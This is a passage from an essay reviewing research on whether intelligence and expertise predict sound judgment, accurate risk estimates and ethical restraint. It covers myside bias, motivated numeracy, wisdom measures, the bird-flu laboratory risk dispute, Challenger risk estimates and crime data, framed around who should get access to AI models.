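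Other experiments gave similar results. When students wrote arguments for and against letting people sell their organs, they produced more for their own side, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with ability. The researchers also found myside bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller in the more able group on any of them.

Intelligence helps when people know they have to set their beliefs aside. For example, if everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are good for their health. The conclusion is false, but the logic is valid. When researchers tell participants to assume the premises and judge only the logic, more intelligent people do better. Without that instruction, they are often no more likely than others to notice that their opinions are influencing them. Stanovich and his colleagues conclude that intelligence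 gives people the ability to override a prior belief, but not the habit of recognising when to do it.

A scientist reviewing a rival's paper usually has something like that instruction, since her job is to look for reasons the result might be wrong. Nothing prompts her to do the same with her own data when she hopes the experiment has worked.

Most of these participants were university students. Their range of ability is narrower than the public's, which will have weakened any correlation. But this can't easily explain why the correlation was zero in several of the studies. If the spread of ability among students were 70% of the spread in the population, a true correlation of 0.3 would fall only to about 0.21. The link in the general population may be above zero, but it is probably weak.

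Intelligent people may also fail to see their own biases. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies of the tendency to think that other people are more prone to biases than oneself. Participants showed this blind spot for many well-known biases, and it was no smaller, and if anything larger, in those with greater cognitive ability.

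The researchers themselves say that most biases are less common among more able people, as a commenter noted in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*. The New Yorker article had wrongly presented this research as showing that clever people are more biased. An intelligent person who believes she is less biased than average may therefore be partly right. But people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so a user's confidence in her own objectivity is weak evidence of how objective she is.

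### Numeracy and politics

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reported that skill with numbers seemed to make political bias worse. The researchers showed 1,111 American adults fictional results from either a trial of a skin cream or a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Everyone saw the same four numbers in a table, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer was either that the cream or ban had worked or that it had made things worse.

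The table was easy to misread. In an invented example, suppose that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. The 200 stands out, but only 67% of the users improved, compared with 80% of the others. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers that were misleading in the same way, and 59% of their participants got the answer wrong.

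About 75% of the most numerate tenth read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the handgun table correctly. Highly numerate people whose political side the handgun data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people do the extra work when the easy reading threatens their side, but accept it when they like it.

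This result became famous, although the original evidence for it was fairly thin. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts by other researchers to reproduce it, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The failures it lists include *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found no sign that the more numerate were more polarised.

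Kahan and Peters replied that the failures might come from small samples that didn't represent the public. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, also disputed whether an early failure was a proper test of the original finding.

To answer this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and tested gun control along with four other divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, this bias was actually smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate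 half (19 points), although the difference could be due to chance.

Some evidence still supports Kahan. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2022) links greater knowledge to more polarised views on immigration, though the researchers accept there could be other explanations. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but the test of whether numeracy changed their bias towards their own side was inconclusive.

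In the large representative study, which is the best evidence available, numeracy neither increased nor reduced partisanship. This mildly supports choosing skilled users, because a numerate security analyst is more likely than an innumerate one to read an unwelcome test result correctly. But she is still more likely to misread an unwelcome result than one she hoped for.

### Why measures of wisdom disagree

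The evidence on wisdom is harder to interpret because psychologists measure wisdom in different ways. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 groups of participants. The overall correlation was 0.115. It was 0.15 when raters judged what participants said about a difficult problem, but only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants described their own wisdom in a questionnaire.

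The rated tests also differ in how strongly they correlate with intelligence. The correlation was 0.22 for the Berlin measure, developed by psychologists at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin. It was 0.05, and not statistically significant, for the measure by Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

Participants in the Berlin test of wisdom think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters give credit for tolerance of other people's values, attention to context and the ability to deal with uncertainty. They also give credit for knowing a lot about human life and how to handle its problems, which gives people with a large vocabulary and good general knowledge an advantage. Across all the wisdom measures, wisdom correlated at 0.21 with tests of acquired knowledge but at only 0.07 with tests of solving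 unfamiliar puzzles.

Grossmann's participants read about a conflict, for example in a letter to an advice column, and predict how it will unfold. Raters check whether participants recognise the limits of their knowledge, take the perspectives of the people involved, expect things to change and look for a compromise. Participants can do all of this without knowing much.

Questionnaires have other problems. They mostly ask people what they are usually like, whereas difficult laboratory problems bring out their best thinking, where intelligence should help most. Foolish people may also rate themselves as wiser than wise people do, because wise people are more aware of their own limits.

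In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), Glück and Weststrate compare psychologists to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. They report that correlations between wisdom measures tend to be no higher than 0.30. In *How to measure wisdom* (2013), Glück and other colleagues had given four of the measures to the same people. Scores on a reasoning test correlated at 0.22 with one wisdom questionnaire and at -0.15 with another. A researcher could therefore conclude that good reasoners are wiser or less wise than other people, depending on the questionnaire.

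Grossmann's measure is probably the most relevant to the safe use of AI, because it comes closest to the wise reasoning that safer judgment calls for. It also has the weakest link to intelligence of the rated tests. The margin of error runs from about -0.01 to 0.11, so the link is weak even at the top of that range. Supporters of expert access could fairly prefer the Berlin measure, since knowledge matters too. An engineer who knows how a hospital ward works is more likely to foresee the effects of a restart at noon. But the Berlin test measures general knowledge about life, and a brilliant engineer may know nothing about hospitals.

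Glück and Weststrate argue that people who reason wisely in a laboratory may not act wisely in a difficult situation unless they can stay calm, empathetic and open-minded under stress. Both tests were taken in a quiet room, so a correlation between them cannot show whether high scorers would act wisely in a crisis.

### Other people's problems and one's own

People also tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) named this effect after the biblical king who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. They ran three experiments with 693 participants in total.

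In the first, half of 104 students in romantic relationships imagined that their partner had admitted to having sex with one of the student's close friends. The other half imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. They then rated how important it was to learn more about the circumstances and to search for a compromise, and how far they had considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the situation might turn out. Students who thought about their friend's relationship scored one standard deviation higher on the combined measure.

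In the second experiment, the researchers asked some students to think about their own situation from the outside, using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". These students reasoned about as wisely as those thinking about a friend. The third experiment compared adults aged 20 to 40 with adults aged 60 to 80. The older adults were no wiser about their own conflicts, and taking an outside view helped both groups by a similar amount.

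A principal investigator is in a similar position when she decides whether her own experiment is safe enough to continue. She may have spent years on it, and a student's thesis may depend on the result. If the same effect applies, she and a colleague would each ask better questions about the other's experiment than about their own. Being clever would not necessarily protect her, and neither would being senior, if seniority works like age.

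But participants in these experiments reasoned about infidelity, which is very different from judging the safety of a scientific project. They also rated much of their own reasoning, and some may have said they considered other perspectives when they didn't do it very well. Being less interested in compromise when your own partner is unfaithful isn't obviously unwise, either. The findings that matter most for safety are about wanting more information and seeing more possible outcomes, because a scientist who does both is more likely to spot a danger in time.

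The experiments give more support for having someone else review a risky project than for choosing a wiser person to run it. The reviewer doesn't have to be a stranger, because the students reasoned better about their best friends than about themselves.

### What selecting for intelligence would achieve

The table applies the selection rule from earlier to people 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence.

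| Part of judgment | Correlation with intelligence | Expected advantage (standard deviations) | Typical member is ahead of | Share worse than the public's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational thinking, latent factor (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 1.08 | 86% of the public | 10% |
| Rational thinking, average for single tests (same study) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 69% | 30% |
| Wisdom, Berlin measure (Dong and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 67% | 32% |
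| Wisdom, all measures (Dong and colleagues) | 0.115 | 0.23 | 59% | 41% |
| Wise reasoning, Grossmann's measure (Dong and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 54% | 46% |

Selecting for intelligence would go a long way toward selecting for judgment if we went by the 0.54 alone, but would barely help if we went by the 0.115. Comparing the two slightly exaggerates the gap, because Burgoyne and colleagues removed measurement error from their figure and Dong and colleagues did not. The average for single rationality tests is a fairer comparison, and it is close to the figure for the Berlin measure. Even so, if 0.115 is right, about four in ten very intelligent people would be less wise than the average member of the public. For myside bias, where the correlation is near zero, about half would be more biased than average.

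Even a correlation of 0.115 would roughly halve the share of people in the bottom 1% for wisdom, if the bell curve holds that far out. But companies select on credentials rather than on intelligence itself. This would halve the advantages in the table if credentials correlate with intelligence at 0.5, as in the earlier illustration.

In the infidelity experiment, thinking about a friend instead of oneself raised scores by one standard deviation, more than four times the advantage in wisdom expected from choosing highly intelligent people. The two figures come from different tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But taking an outside view requires almost no effort, and employers can ask existing staff to do it.

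These estimates all come from students or members of the public, not elite scientists. If a sample like the one in Atlanta matched the general population, only about eight people in it would be 2 standard deviations above average, so the table relies on a pattern seen mostly among less able people continuing at the top. Virologists and security engineers also have years of training in checking their work, which could make them better at problems in their own field than the table suggests. But a scientist judging her own project often has a grant, her career and her reputation at stake, which the participants did not.

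## Are able people and experts more careful and accurate about risk?

Estimating risks accurately and being cautious about them are separate parts of safer judgment. Intelligence seems to help people estimate risks accurately, but it is almost unrelated to how much risk they will accept. Expertise can also make estimates more accurate, but only under certain conditions. Without those conditions, experts using the same accident records have produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

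### Willingness to take risks

Researchers usually measure willingness to take risks by offering people gambles for money. They call someone risk averse if she prefers a safe option to a riskier one that pays at least as much on average, such as a guaranteed $50 over a coin toss for $110. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies, with 90,723 participants, of gambles where people could win money but not lose it. More intelligent people were slightly less risk averse, with a correlation of -0.07. The paper found no reliable link in 41 studies where people could win or lose, or in 12 where they could only lose.

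By the selection rule used earlier, people 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 0.14 standard deviations less risk averse than average. If this carried over to dangerous research, very clever users would be slightly more willing to take risks. But this difference may come from how researchers measure risk aversion.

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a list of 20 choices. Each choice is between a sure payment and a coin toss for $300. The sure payment starts at $0 and rises by $10 each time, up to $190. The toss is worth $150 on average, so somebody who cares only about average winnings will take it in the first 15 choices, have no preference in the 16th, and take the sure payment in the last four. Somebody who answers at random will take the toss about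 ten times, so the researchers will record them as cautious.

If less able people answer at random more often, a list like this makes them look more cautious than they are, and makes able people look bold by comparison. A list on which the sure payment was usually the better deal would make less able people look bolder than they are. Some evidence supports this. In a study of 672 students in Zurich, about 6% switched back and forth between the two options, which makes little sense when the payment only rises, and students with lower ability scores did it more. Across the research that Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues reviewed, the average correlation between ability and risk aversion was -0.10 with lists that make random answers look cautious, and close to zero with the others.

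Their 62 correlations from 30 studies averaged -0.03, with a plausible range from -0.08 to 0.02. Lilleholt had also checked whether the make-up of the list mattered and found no effect in gambles that people could only win. So the two reviews differ on the explanation, but both found a very weak link or none.

Random errors that look like caution in a study's results can be dangerous at work, where a technician who occasionally forgets a step puts her colleagues at risk. If able people make fewer such errors, that is an advantage, but it doesn't make them more prudent. Lilleholt points out that intelligence is strongly related to how well people understand risks, but some people who understand a risk well may still be too willing to take it, or too reluctant.

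These gambles also differ from the choices that matter most here, because the participants risked small sums and bore any losses themselves. A scientist who hurries an experiment may gain a publication while her neighbours bear most of the danger. Neither review measured how people behave when the harm would fall on somebody else.

### Intelligence and accuracy

Intelligence is more useful for judging how likely something is. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. The researchers could check every forecast against what happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the better forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics. The participants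 were more intelligent than average, so their narrower range of scores probably weakened the measured link between intelligence and accuracy.

But talent only partly explained the best forecasters' accuracy. They also treated forecasting as a skill that needed deliberate practice, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Mellers et al. (2014) tested training and teamwork by randomly assigning forecasters, and found that both improved accuracy. Because the assignment was random, differences in ability can't explain these gains. An employer could offer the same training to its existing staff.

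In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), University of Bath economist Chris Dawson examined data on 3,946 people over 50 in England who had estimated their chances of living to certain ages. He compared their estimates with official life tables and accounted for differences in health and lifestyle. The lowest-scoring 2.5% on intelligence made errors more than twice as large as the highest-scoring 2.5%, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). Dawson found the same pattern using genetic variants linked to intelligence, which suggests that intelligence itself is part of the cause.

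That twofold gap is between people at opposite ends of the intelligence scale, whereas an access programme would be choosing very able people over average ones. If errors shrink steadily as intelligence rises, the top 2.5% would make errors about two-thirds the size of the average person's, which is a worthwhile but partial improvement.

*Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) used a British survey that asked 36,312 people, year after year, whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. It compared their answers with the change in their household income, counting any change of less than 5% as "about the same". Only 31% of the predictions were right. The most able people were 22% more likely to be right than the least able, 35% less likely to be too optimistic, and 53% more likely to be too pessimistic.

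Greater ability therefore changed the direction of people's errors more than it reduced their number. That may be good for safety, since a pessimist about a containment system will check it more often than an optimist. But the measure is crude, because it counts anyone who answered "about the same" and then had a 6% rise in income as a pessimist.

### How well experts forecast

Knowing a subject helps people predict it, but only up to a point. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. But specialists were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, often beat both.

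The experts were also overconfident. How they thought mattered more than how much they knew. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily did better. Those who explained most events with one big theory did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty. Tetlock suggests that their knowledge gave them more material to defend what they already believed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed a more recent comparison. Some of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential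 risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters, who weren't specialists. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is one of the few direct comparisons between experts and the public. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

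The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. On four questions about AI, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For example, the experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both predictions were far too high.

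In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. A handful of questions can't establish that experts generally overestimate how quickly their field will advance, but people who choose to work on a technology may well be inclined to believe in it.

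### The dispute over influenza research

Everyone can eventually check the answer to a tournament question, but the chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic is much harder to check, and experts have disagreed about it enormously. One such disagreement was over research on whether bird flu could become able to spread between people. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use in such experiments because influenza affects them much as it affects humans. In late 2014, the US government paused new funding for research of this kind.

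In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre, supported the pause. They started from US records of four infections among laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). Based on several models, they put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

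After allowing for how many people such a pandemic might infect and kill, they estimated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, such as the extra precautions in many of these laboratories. It might also be too low, partly because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels.

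Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that records from ordinary laboratories are of little use for judging his own. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, and were vaccinated against the strain. After any possible exposure, they would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Allowing for each precaution in turn, he concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years.

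The table breaks the gap into steps. It converts Fouchier's per-person figures into figures for his laboratory, where ten people had access. The last column shows the factor by which each step lowers his estimate.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past infections counted | 4 | Fewer than 1, because none involved a virus | 4 |
| Unit of exposure | Each laboratory | Each person with access | 3.4 |
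| Special equipment, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed to cut infections tenfold | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| **Chance of an infection per laboratory-year** | **0.2%** | **1 in a million** | **2,000** |
| Virus released by an infected worker | No adjustment | Vaccine and drugs cut it a hundredfold | 100 |
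| Quarantine | No adjustment | Cuts contacts a hundredfold | 100 |
| Spread between humans | Like pandemic flu | Half as easily | 2 |
| **Chance that an infection spreads** | **5% to 60%** | **0.00025% to 0.003%** | **20,000** |
| **Chance of both per laboratory-year** | **0.01% to 0.1%** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **40 million** |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000, while all the other steps together account for about 400. Fouchier says nobody has an exact figure for how well individual safety measures work, and he assumed the factor of 10. He has more basis for the quarantine figure, since an adult would ordinarily meet about 100 people in five days and a quarantined worker would meet at most a partner. Still, most of the disagreement comes from numbers that nobody had measured in a laboratory like his.

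Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged nearly every step. They argued that seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By a standard statistical rule, it could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is close to their original figure. They also objected to counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, because some of them are rarely there. Records of hours worked in one US institute's laboratories suggested about one infection for every 100 full-time years of work.

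They accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated or got prompt treatment, so the recorded infections happened despite those measures. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Neither drugs nor quarantine would help unless somebody noticed the infection before it spread.

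Their most important objection was about human error. In three then-recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dangerous material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated workers at the first laboratory can't protect staff at a second one who don't know what they have received.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people, and that the death rate might be far lower than the 60% at the top of his critics' range. His critics replied that he had earlier described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that scientists had justified the research by saying that ferrets help predict what will happen in humans. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, they said, the risk would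 be a quarter of their estimate but still exceptionally high, and health officials who relied on the research would be chasing harmless strains three times out of four.

Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than most, perhaps much safer, and his critics had accepted that an assessment should allow for extra precautions. But his final figure depends on the precautions failing independently, and a single mistake can defeat several at once. Suppose that infections would occur at his critics' rate without his safeguards, and that the safeguards work as he says in 999 cases out of 1,000 but all fail in the remaining case, such as a mislabelled tube. The total risk would then be about 40,000 times his estimate. To justify his figure, he would have to be almost certain that he had thought of everything that could go wrong, and people who run complicated laboratories rarely can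 be.

Fouchier also noted that a decade of similar studies had produced no recorded infections. This is reassuring, but it doesn't help much in deciding between the two estimates. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, ten laboratories would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

Fouchier declared that he worked in the field, had public funding for it and held a patent on a related technique. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no laboratory at stake, although they had argued publicly against this research. They wanted people with no clear personal interest to direct the official risk assessment, which would have excluded Fouchier and arguably themselves.

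### Engineers and managers at NASA

Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but he also had more to lose if it closed, so it is hard to know how much his stake affected his estimate. We can look at knowledge and incentives separately in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, because people with different jobs estimated the same risk and NASA later flew enough missions to test their estimates.

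The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, which killed seven people. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

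Feynman offered two explanations. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had communicated remarkably badly with their own engineers.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets without causing a disaster, and NASA took this as a sign that the seals were safe. When a seal had eroded a third of the way to failure, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Misreading the evidence was a failure of understanding, even if it suited the schedule.

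But lack of knowledge can't fully explain the decision to launch. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in such cold weather. Officials at NASA, Thiokol's customer, challenged the recommendation. According to the commission, a senior manager at Thiokol then told Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. He still knew as much about the seals, but he was now under pressure to think about them as a manager.

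Feynman also collected estimates of how often the main engines would cause a mission to fail. An independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines at least as well as anyone, so their optimism seems to have come more from working for the manufacturer than from ignorance. They may still have been closer to the truth than the independent engineer, because NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure. But NASA improved the engines after 1986, so the later record is an imperfect test of these estimates.

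Incentives and ignorance probably reinforced each other. Managers who wanted good news would have heard fewer warnings, because engineers learn which reports are unwelcome. Myside bias can make even an honest manager too quick to accept a comforting estimate.

### When expertise makes estimates better

Some experts are very good at estimating risk. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters make hundreds of predictions a year and learn the next day whether it rained. They also have little reason to prefer one answer to another.

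Daniel Kahneman studied people's errors and Gary Klein admired experienced professionals, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a proper chance to learn from feedback. The forecasting tournament provided this kind of practice by asking many questions and scoring every answer. Tetlock's political experts had rarely had their predictions scored.

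The same person can meet these conditions in one part of her job and not in another. A security analyst who judges whether attackers could exploit a flaw may learn within days whether she was right, and she sees many flaws in a year, so her estimates should improve with experience. She has far less experience to draw on when she estimates the chance of a catastrophic attack on her company in the next decade. Similarly, a virologist learns quickly how often an assay fails, but could work for forty years without seeing the kind of accident that Lipsitch and Fouchier argued about.

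Feedback also helps less when an expert has a stake in the answer. NASA interpreted repeated warnings from its damaged seals as reassurance. Asking several people can help, since their individual errors partly cancel out. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But combining forecasts does little to correct an error that everyone shares, and colleagues in one laboratory may also share a stake in the answer.

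Even a good forecasting record may not show whom to trust about the rarest and worst risks. The tournament's experts gave a median estimate of 6% for human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants had forecast the previous three years and their views on such long-term risks.

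## Does intelligence or expertise predict ethical restraint?

Someone who judges a danger accurately can still cause it on purpose if they lack ethical restraint. The evidence on whether more intelligent people have more of this restraint is mixed. They have fewer criminal convictions and cooperate more in some experiments, but they score no higher on psychologists' main measure of honesty. Expertise doesn't guarantee restraint either, even when the expertise is in ethics.

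### Crime records

The best evidence for preferring intelligent users comes from Finland and Sweden, where the armed forces tested large numbers of young men. Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared the scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 with official records of their offences. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, with some sign of a bend at the lowest and highest scores. On a scale of 1 to 9, men who scored 1 to 3 were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men who scored 7 to 9, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Thompson (2015), *Dull minds and criminal acts*.

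Intelligent men may also come from more fortunate families, which could explain the difference. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, tested this with 700,514 Swedish men and their convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and arson. Overall, in their statistical model, a man 2 standard deviations above average in ability was about one-sixth as likely to have a violent conviction as an average man. Among full brothers, who share parents and usually a home, the link was about half as strong, which would make the abler man roughly two-fifths as likely as the average one. Errors in the ability test can explain some of that drop but probably not all of it, so family background seems to explain some of the link, but less than half.

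Even two-fifths would be a large reduction, but the benefit may be smaller among the kind of people who apply for access to an AI model. A meta-analysis of long-term studies looked separately at people at high and low risk of offending. In the high-risk group, the odds of avoiding offending were 2.32 times as high for the more intelligent. If half of the less intelligent avoided offending, that would mean about 70% of the more intelligent did. In the low-risk group, the ratio was only 1.33, and the margin of error (0.88 to 2.01) included no benefit. If 90% of the less intelligent avoided offending, that would mean about 92% of the more intelligent did. A virologist with a doctorate and a steady job is more like the people in the low-risk group.

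### Crimes that nobody records

Clever offenders may also be harder to catch. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found, in a long-running American survey, that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. Conviction records will therefore make intelligent people look more law-abiding than they are.

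For this to explain the whole Finnish result, with equal shares of offenders in the top and bottom groups, the authorities would have had to convict offenders in the bottom group 3.6 times as often. That is hard to believe for assault, where the victim can often identify the attacker, but easier to believe for embezzlement or data theft, which an employer may not notice for years. Stewart-Williams also points out in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the records covered only ages 15 to 21. Few people that young have had the chance to falsify accounts or take a sample from a laboratory freezer.

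In *Criminal Genius* (2016), James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, describes a survey of 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and a comparison group of 756 with an average of 115.4. Both groups reported whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. According to Quartz, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72, including fraud, arson and kidnapping, and fewer convictions per offence.

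The survey has serious weaknesses. Oleson recruited his high-IQ group from a society for people with exceptional scores, from elite universities and from prisons. His comparison group consisted of students on a distance-learning course and included no prison sample. He surveyed the first group in 1997 and the second in 2004. He had to estimate some participants' IQs from their education or occupation, and to turn answers such as "a few" and "many" into numbers. Some participants may have boasted, including one who claimed to have committed more than a dozen unsolved murders.

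Oleson's comparison group had an average IQ about one standard deviation above the public's, so the survey can't show that geniuses offend more than ordinary people. Schwartz told Quartz that offending in his own highest category was slightly raised but still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores. Oleson's survey is more useful as a warning about which crimes official records miss. Its white-collar offences included misreporting taxes, trading on privileged information and hacking into a computer, and the share of people admitting to at least one rose with IQ.

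Some of Oleson's interviewees thought that ordinary people needed conventional rules, but that their own analysis of right and wrong was at least as good as those rules. This attitude could be dangerous in a laboratory. A biologist might never steal anything and still decide that a containment rule was meant for less capable colleagues and didn't apply to her.

### Cooperation that pays

Experiments avoid the problem of undetected crime because the researchers see every choice. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments in which 792 people played a series of games for money at a British university. In the main experiment, the researchers used a test of pattern puzzles to divide participants into higher- and lower-scoring groups, but didn't tell them how the groups were chosen.

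Participants then played in pairs, each choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a pair could expect three more rounds on average. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 2 points immediately but could lose 23 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

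The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80% to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40%. Much of the gap came from lower-scoring players who defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and his colleagues think these players often lost sight of a good long-term plan when a small immediate gain was available.

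This is a large effect, and keeping to a sensible plan is valuable in a laboratory too. But the more intelligent players weren't kinder. When asked afterwards why they cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to say it felt like the right thing to do. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, so that a pair could expect only one more, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The researchers conclude that intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators".

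When people were separated by ability, the higher-scoring groups cooperated no more than mixed groups, to within the margin of error, and the lower-scoring groups did worse. In a later experiment involving some of the same researchers, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because abler players had less trust in less able partners (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*).

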